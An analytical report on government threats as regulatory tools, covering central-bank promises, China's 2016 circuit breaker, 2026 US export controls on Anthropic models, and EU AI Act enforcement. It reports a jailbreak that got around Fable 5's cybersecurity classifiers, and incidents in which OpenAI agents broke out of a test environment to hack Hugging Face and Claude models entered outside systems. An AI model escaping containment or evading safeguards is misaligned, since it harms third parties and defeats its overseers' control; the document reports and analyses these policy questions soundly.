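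That condition is hard to reconcile with a promise of unlimited purchases, and the conflict might have mattered a great deal if a country had applied. But Italian and Spanish yields kept falling during 2014 while the case was pending. The ECB was also cutting interest rates by then, so it is unclear how much the OMT promise still contributed.

### Four days of the Chinese circuit breaker

A *circuit breaker* stops trading after a large price move, to give investors time to think. China's first market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. IBTimes India's *China halts stock trading after 7% slump activates circuit breaker* (2016) explains that it stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, rose or fell by 5 percent. If the move reached 7 percent, the market closed for the rest of the day.

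The index reached both thresholds on the first day. Shares fell from the opening, and trading stopped at about 13:13, according to the CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). When it resumed, prices dropped again and the market closed within minutes. On Thursday the first halt came at 9:42, 12 minutes after the opening, and the market shut for the day at around 10:00, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016), so investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) reported that the authorities suspended the system that day, after only four days in force.

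Many critics blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders sell faster as a halt approaches because they fear being unable to sell later, and their selling brings on the halt. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modeled this mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, trading surges and prices swing much more sharply near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support the model's predictions.

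The evidence from China itself is harder to interpret. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied the halts of 4 and 7 January and found that they failed to calm the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to volatility and speculation. The magnet effect also appears in research on individual shares. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at shares that hit their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. But the sample was small, and the study examined rushes to buy before a ceiling, which differ from rushes to sell before a halt.

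Other researchers tested whether the Chinese market was more likely to reach the second threshold once it had hit the first, and found no such effect. The breaker operated on only two days, so no test of this kind can be conclusive.

Chinese investors had another reason to sell that week. After a crash in 2015, the government had banned shareholders with more than 5 percent of a company from selling for six months, and the ban was due to end on Friday 8 January. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2016) reports that some analysts expected sales of more than 1 trillion yuan. Anyone who believed them would want to sell first, with or without a circuit breaker. Shares rose by about 2 percent on the Friday, after the breaker had been removed, but the authorities had also announced new limits on sales by large shareholders. The following Monday,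 the market fell by about 5 percent with no breaker in place.

The circuit breaker probably did not start the fall, but there is better evidence that it made the fall faster. Its design made this more likely because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart. When trading resumed after the first halt, everyone knew that the market might soon close until the next day. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes after falls of 7 and 13 percent, and the market closes for the day only after a fall of 20 percent. American shares hit the first threshold on four days in March 2020 but never reached the second on those days.

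*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a trading halt triggered by volatility pulls prices toward it less than one triggered by a set price level. Nobody has shown that a volatility trigger would have worked in Shanghai.

### Why some announcements stop a rush and others start one

Traders reacted differently in these cases because each had to guess what the others would do, and the announcements changed how much a trader would lose by guessing wrong. The following example uses invented numbers to show this.

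Suppose a Spanish bond will pay 100 if investors keep lending to Spain, but only 40 if enough of them sell. An investor can sell today for 80. If she thinks the probability that enough others will sell is *p*, holding the bond is worth 100 − 60*p* to her, which beats selling only when *p* is below one-third. Either outcome can therefore sustain itself, because investors hold when they trust each other to hold and sell when they expect a rush.

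Now the central bank promises to pay 95 for the bond if others sell, and the investor believes with probability *c* that it will keep its word. If the rush comes, she can expect

40 + 55*c*

and once *c* is above about 0.73, this is more than 80. Holding is then her best choice even if she is certain that everyone else will sell. Other investors can work this out too, so nobody sells and the central bank buys nothing. A promise that she only half believes still helps, because she will now hold unless *p* is above about 0.62.

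The ECB's promise raised the payoff from waiting. Its purchases had no limit, and it could create as many euros as it needed, so investors did not need to be among the first to sell. It would share losses equally with other bondholders rather than be repaid ahead of them. Confidence could also partly solve the problem, because cheaper borrowing made both governments more likely to repay.

Paulson's promise had no stated limit either, but it could not make the mortgage companies solvent. Their losses came from loans that borrowers would not repay, whatever traders believed. Shareholders who kept their shares would recover something if the firms survived without help, but almost nothing if the Treasury stepped in. A more credible promise would have reassured lenders, but it would also have given shareholders more reason to sell, because a rescue would have seemed more likely.

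A circuit breaker can give traders a reason to sell early, because a halt would leave them unable to sell. Suppose a trader can sell a share now for 94, or for 95 if she waits and the market recovers. If the market falls further, she can still sell for 93 when there is no breaker, but with one she may be locked in until the next day, when she expects only 90. Without a breaker, she should wait if she thinks the chance of a further fall is below one-half, but with one she should wait only if it is below one-fifth. Each sale also moves the index closer to the level that triggers the breaker, which raises that chance for everybody else.

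A trigger is riskier when the people it affects can see it approaching and can set it off themselves. Published capital thresholds for banks carry some of this risk. Traders cannot set off a trigger based on something outside their control, such as a missed inspection deadline, although they may still react once they hear of it.

The same reasoning applies when a regulator threatens to sanction a firm, except that here customers, lenders and investors decide whether to leave. Suppose a suspended licence would cost a firm 20, and losing customers because of the suspension would cost it another 80. If customers leave only after the regulator acts, the firm can save 100 by complying, so the threat is five times as strong as it would be without the market response.

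But customers may leave as soon as they hear the threat, as some of Arthur Andersen's clients did before its indictment became public. The firm then loses 80 whatever it does, and complying saves it only 20. To avoid this, the regulator has to give customers a reason to wait. It can state publicly what the firm must do to end the threat, and protect customers if the firm fails to do it, as deposit insurance does for small savers.

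If news of a threat could unsettle markets, the regulator may have to keep it private and act quickly, which leaves little room for the slow escalation that Braithwaite recommends. Jester and colleagues say the Treasury avoided long negotiations with Fannie and Freddie because news of the talks would almost certainly have leaked and caused further market distress.

When the two firms accepted the takeover in September 2008, Paulson had another threat in reserve that required no new law. According to Swagel, he could have said publicly that he could not in good conscience invest taxpayers' money in them, and traders' reaction would have brought the firms down. He never had to say it. The threat may have influenced the firms, but the Treasury had also helped their regulator build a strong legal case for taking them over without their consent. If the firms had refused, carrying out the threat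 would have set off the collapse that Paulson was trying to prevent.

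## US export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two models that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, already had in service. It moved even faster than the Treasury had against Fannie and Freddie in 2008, when the Treasury acted quickly because it feared leaks. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within hours, and the government lifted the controls 18 days later. Officials have since pointed to the episode as a reason for other AI developers to cooperate, so a power that nobody had used in this way before has become a standing threat.

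### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In late February and early March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

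On 2 June the White House issued an executive order on AI security. It set up a voluntary framework in which developers can let the government examine an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq (2026) points out that the order expressly creates no compulsory licence or permit.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a few trusted partners for cyber defence. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful cybersecurity requests and block the response.

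Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of these safeguards (a *jailbreak*) and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House on 11 June. Senior officials discussed them the next day, and at 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

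The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic then sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Fable 5 remained restricted.

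Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach forbidden users. Public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

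### Two accounts of the warning

Three officials told Cai and Haslett that, before the government acted, senior colleagues had spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his charge that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

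Anthropic's side says the order came without proper warning. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports, citing a person close to the company, that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had received no detailed concerns beforehand. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and calls the dispute a misunderstanding.

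Both accounts of the timing could be true, because officials could have spent a day asking by telephone for a withdrawal without sending Anthropic a technical report.

The two sides disagree more directly about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake.

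The government also said it had done its own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these export controls. He told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). However, people close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies in the same department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch only days before the decision.

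Other developers would draw opposite lessons from these accounts. If the government's account is right, officials tried persuasion first and used a severe power only after the company refused. That is roughly what Braithwaite recommends, though they skipped the intermediate steps of his pyramid. If the company's account is right, a developer that had submitted its model for testing still lost it over a minor flaw that rival models also had.

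### Is using a model remotely an export?

BIS can impose a licence requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The letter is private and takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a general rule normally requires. BIS has used these letters for years to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that such letters usually concern dealings with particular customers and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

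Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The second is a regulation about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

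The greater legal doubt is whether anything left the country. A person using Fable 5 sends a prompt over the internet and receives a reply, but the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the servers that run it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think BIS already had that power.

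Export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expresses doubt that a chat with a model counts as a release, because BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not.

The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through *distillation*, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay disputes this argument because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

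Rozenshtein, a law professor who is more sympathetic to the government, argues that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That argument would support blocking those answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

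Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but its customer Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the judge little to decide.

A threat with a doubtful legal basis can still work if the target can't risk waiting for a court to rule. Lutnick's letter warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. But because of the legal doubt, the next developer might sue and win, and the government would then lose the power over every developer. EPA runs the same risk in the Pebble litigation.

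### From one letter to a standing threat

Kessler was the first official to use the June order as a warning to the rest of the industry. In July, a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, since the review process was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the process.

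On 29 September the heads or senior executives of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House promising internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. Trump called these standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

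The force's powers were unclear at first. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The force held its first meeting on 15 October and set up three committees, a risk study and a working group on carrying out the accord. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the government formally established the force for 120 days. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, which suggests that the force cannot impose sanctions itself.

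Michael made a more explicit threat in an interview the day after the meeting. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said they were, and added that the government had many other tools (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). As proof that it would act, he said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* summarised his position as a vow to use such tools on companies that do not cooperate.

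The only trigger for this threat is failure to cooperate, and cooperation can mean almost anything from answering a telephone call to cancelling a release. This vagueness has some advantages for officials, because if they named an exact limit, they might set it in the wrong place, and developers could go right up to it. But a developer that cannot tell what is required may also give way on matters unrelated to safety.

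The vagueness is more harmful because Michael's committee is also responsible for designing ways for developers to notify the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A company that discovers a jailbreak in its own model has to decide how fully to report it, knowing that a jailbreak led to the controls on Anthropic. Critics of Hayne's policy for Australian banks similarly worried that firms expecting a lawsuit would tell their regulator less. Officials could reduce this risk by promising to punish concealment and treat prompt reports leniently.

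### Did the first use make the threat more credible?

Developers now know that the government will restrict a commercial model used by hundreds of millions of people, and how fast it can do so. In that sense, the first use of the power must have made the threat of using it again more credible. But like the earlier sanctions on SMU and Arthur Andersen, it also showed how much damage the power does and mobilised opposition to it.

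The US government lifted the controls once Anthropic had added a safeguard. This gave the company a reason to comply and kept open the option of imposing the controls again. Tit-for-tat regulation depends on regulators easing penalties in this way when a company cooperates.

Several developers cooperated afterwards. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. At the administration's request, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. The September accord followed these commitments.

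Much of this cooperation had begun before Lutnick's letter. Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and for ten weeks on the approach behind the June executive order. On 10 June, two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic did not need a threat to accept some oversight, because it was already asking for more.

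OpenAI also had its own reasons. Mayer Brown quotes a developer, evidently OpenAI, calling a staged release "the strongest path to broader availability" of its models. OpenAI may have feared the treatment Anthropic had received, or expected approval to reassure customers. By the time of the accord, developers also had other worries, including a reported FTC investigation of OpenAI, whose agents had hacked another company.

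No group of developers missed the news from June, so none can serve as a comparison. Better evidence would be a developer that had planned to refuse a burdensome request and changed its mind because of the controls. Such decisions, like the settlements that followed EPA's veto threats, happen in private, and companies seldom announce that they gave in.

Even a credible threat can fail if the target expects to be sanctioned whether or not it complies. A developer that believes officials mainly target companies they dislike has little to gain from cooperating.

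Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives developers some reason to think this way. In late August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026). Her ruling concerned the supply chain designation, a different power, and doesn't show that the export controls were retaliation. But Hegseth had publicly celebrated the controls, and they did not apply to OpenAI's models. Developers who believe the government's account would learn to agree when officials ask, while those who suspect a grudge would learn to stay on good terms with the administration, which is not the same as making models safer.

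### Customers and rivals

The controls applied to foreigners, but Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so American customers lost the models too. This made the sanction much more severe than its wording suggested. It also interrupted work the government wanted to continue, because partners were using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

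Mondaq reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it can separate foreign users from American ones, a similar order in future would leave its domestic business running. The government would then find the power easier to use, but each use would do the company less harm.

Foreign customers had more reason to look for other suppliers. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push buyers towards alternatives, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop them. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and accepts that it may have reflected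 a legitimate security concern. But a hospital or bank choosing a supplier cares less about the motive for the order than about whether it might lose the service.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the controls did little for security while comparable models remained available, and that the government's reversal showed how hard they were to sustain. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while the controls were in force. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had succeeded more often.

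The strength of this argument depends on what the jailbreak unlocked. If it unlocked only abilities that other models already had, as Anthropic's tests indicate, withdrawing Fable 5 achieved little. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. If the jailbreak had unlocked those abilities in Fable 5, attackers could not have got the same help from GPT-5.5.

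The reversal is also ambiguous evidence. The government may have lifted the controls because rivals offered similar models, or because Anthropic had fixed the problem officials had complained about. Lutnick gave the second reason, which also let him end an unpopular measure without appearing to retreat.

The article compares the controls with American attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, which failed because anyone could copy the software and the mathematics was public. The comparison fits models whose weights anyone can download better than it fits Fable 5, because Anthropic kept the weights and could stop all use within hours. A company that runs its model as a service is therefore much easier to sanction than one that has published the weights, regardless of which model is more dangerous.

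Competition makes the threat of export controls stronger but the controls themselves less effective. A developer fears controls that apply to it alone because its customers can switch to a competitor. That competitor can then supply the capability that the government wanted to restrict. Controls on every comparable model would prevent this but would harm customers far more. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers.

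### Threats as a substitute for rules

Tim Wu, an American law professor, defended government by threat in a 2011 essay, *Agency Threats*. By threats he meant public or private warnings of official action, such as speeches or letters, that aim to change specific behaviour. He thought they work best in fast-changing industries where the facts are unclear. A formal rule made too early can put a bad guess into law for years and lead to long court cases, while doing nothing leaves the public without influence at a critical time. Officials can instead use a threat and adapt it as they learn. Wu accepted that threats are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

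One of his examples was a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then head of the FCC, who told internet providers to respect four user freedoms. The agency later investigated a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the case.

In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Brito replied that Wu had offered a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can investigate, invite comments or begin writing a rule and later drop it, and American law allows emergency rules. Officials who know too little to write a good rule may also know too little to make a good threat. Brito worried more that threats free officials from predictable procedures. He noted that courts later found the FCC had no authority to impose rules of the kind Powell had announced, and said a safety agency's threats had driven a toy manufacturer out of business.

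Frontier AI fits Wu's description of a fast-changing industry well. But Wu was defending warnings that an agency could not enforce, as an alternative to binding law, and Lutnick's letter was a binding order. The later remarks by Kessler and Michael are closer to what Wu had in mind, though their force comes from that order.

Brito's alternatives were partly available. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control under a temporary category in its export list, which would tell all developers which capabilities concern the government. In November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips through an interim rule, which takes effect before public comment ends. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies to chips bound for data centres that give Chinese-owned companies more than a stated amount of computing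 power. The rule shows that BIS can publish a numerical threshold for remote access, although it does not regulate the use of AI models.

Nobody could have written such a rule in the day after Jassy raised his concerns, so the need for speed is a good argument for the emergency letter in June. But there was still no published standard in October, when Michael was threatening to use the power again, and the need for speed does little to justify that delay.

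After Michael's interview, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that no threshold defines when a company has failed to keep its promises, that nobody has said which agency decides, and that the government need not publish its reasons. It argued that under these conditions, agreements that are voluntary on paper may result from *jawboning*, informal pressure by officials to get what they have not formally required. A president could use the same pressure against a company whose models he considered politically biased, which would threaten free speech.

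The institute overstates its case when it says that a company cannot go to court. Legion sued over the export controls, and Anthropic won its case over the supply chain designation in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which called the government's record "slim". But that ruling came about six months after the designation, whereas the export controls lasted 18 days. Judicial review can discourage officials from repeating an abuse, but it is too slow to protect a company that must decide within 90 minutes.

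Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) also finds a lack of proportionate remedies when testers find a problem. If officials had been able to set a repair deadline or suspend only the affected uses, they could have done so before restricting the whole model. Instead, they had to choose between a request that Anthropic could refuse and an order that took its models away from everyone.

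## The European Union's staged powers over AI models

European regulators have the intermediate powers that American officials lacked in June. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*, must also assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

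The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### The steps and their conditions

The table summarises the powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the Act, as published in the European Commission's online edition. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market.

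| Step | What permits it | Protection for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission needs it to assess compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation of a model | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | The AI Office must first consult a board of member states |
| Request to meet basic duties, such as documentation | The request is "necessary and appropriate" | Dialogue, if the AI Office offers it |
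| Request to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The request is "necessary and appropriate" | Dialogue, if the AI Office offers it |
| Fine | The provider broke the Act or refused an earlier step, intentionally or negligently | Preliminary findings, a chance to reply and court review |

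The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluating a model. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it. It can also demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, and make the provider switch off logs that would record what the testers did.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every offence. Because the maximum depends on the previous year's turnover, a developer whose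 revenue has since doubled would face a fine of at most 1.5 percent of its current turnover.

Providers get the most protection when the Commission seeks to fine them. They have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and their outside lawyers and experts can see the Commission's file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each new request restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

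Article 93, which covers withdrawal and recall, sets no such timetable. A recital (an explanatory passage) of the Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, fills part of the gap by giving providers the procedural rights in an existing EU product safety law. These normally include a hearing before the authority acts, except in urgent cases.

### Can the Commission skip steps?

Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate from information requests to evaluations to corrective measures. The Commission will probably use them in that order, but the Act seldom requires it to. The AI Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk without asking for documents first, and the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act even if it has not requested anything from the provider.

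Only a request to reduce a systemic risk depends on an earlier evaluation. The Commission can ask for a model to be withdrawn without one, so on paper it needs less evidence to do that than to ask for a new safeguard. In practice, a court would probably ask why a milder measure was not enough, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

The procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach before a full inquiry. A provider might challenge such an order because the Act provides for the Commission to set procedural rules, and Articles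 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures.

None of these steps is automatic, unlike those triggered by capital thresholds for American banks. The closest thing to an outside trigger is an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). An alert can prompt an evaluation, but the AI Office may decide against one.

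The Act also gives providers reasons to settle early. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It can reopen any proceedings for a fine if the provider breaks them. Christoph adds that companies that signed a voluntary code of practice can expect more trust, and those that did not can expect more requests for information. Harrington's model of pollution control relied on a similar difference in treatment.

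### Requests since August 2026

Enforcement began after several accidents. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The Commission sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be when the news became public, since the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, posted about the requests that weekend.

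The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The second set is a clear example of escalation, because the Commission used a formal power on companies that had not responded to an informal approach. The number that now publish summaries will be a good early test of whether the power works.

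The requests were probably legally binding, as Mondaq says, although Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". A company can ignore a simple request about an AI *system*, a product built on a model, but Article 91 makes no such exception for simple requests about models. It requires that the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that does not.

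On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier made the threat in public, as Schelling would advise, but he set no deadline and did not say what a company would have to do to avoid a recall. The Commission can therefore let the threat drop without visibly retreating.

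*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Commission, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Scientific Panel also held a special meeting that month on models escaping control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

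Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was studying the replies. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since.

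Asked what would follow, Virkkunen said the first actions are always requests for information but investigations were also possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The "investigation" in October therefore seems to have been an inquiry by letter. As of 9 November, the Commission had publicly used only the first of its staged powers, requesting information, but had done so at least twice with the same two companies.

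### Models that stay in the laboratory

The Commission may lack authority over the incidents it is asking about. According to the European Commission's guidance, the rules cover providers that place a model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The provider's duties begin if it later puts the model on the market.

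Lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers an escape during testing. Hardwareluxx notes that the exemption does not extend to tests under real-world conditions, but the companies had meant these tests to be isolated. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. That fits the law's purpose, but the lawyers' reading fits the text better, because the definition depends on whether the provider has released the model, not on what the model does before release.

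The exemption covers only the period before release, so it is much weaker for a model that was already on sale when it escaped. The extent of the Commission's powers could therefore depend on the answer to the November question about which models caused the incidents.

The Commission's strongest powers have little use for a model that its developer never releases. The Commission cannot withdraw a model from a market the model has not entered, and an interim order could delay the release but not stop the developer from running the model internally. The delay might even keep the model longer in the kind of test environment from which the agents escaped. The Commission can still put pressure on a developer that sells other models in Europe, but it would need to show that the developer had broken a rule that applies to those models.

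### Would the Commission carry out the threat?

The AI Office has few staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 work on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36. Pour Demain, a think tank cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The British groceries adjudicator manages with about nine, but he hears about supermarkets' late payments from suppliers, while the AI Office has to find dangerous behaviour in models that their own developers do not fully understand.

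The Commission also depends heavily on what companies report. Virkkunen said that it had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ASIC had a similar problem with banks that reported their own breaches. The AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those environments are ready, the Commission's extensive legal right of access is less useful than it appears.

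A recall would also hurt Europeans. Hospitals, banks and software companies that had built services on a model would have to replace it at short notice, as Anthropic's customers had to when the June export controls took its models offline. Providers can therefore reasonably expect the Commission to hesitate. A threat to block a new model before release is more believable, because nobody depends on it yet and customers can keep using the old one.

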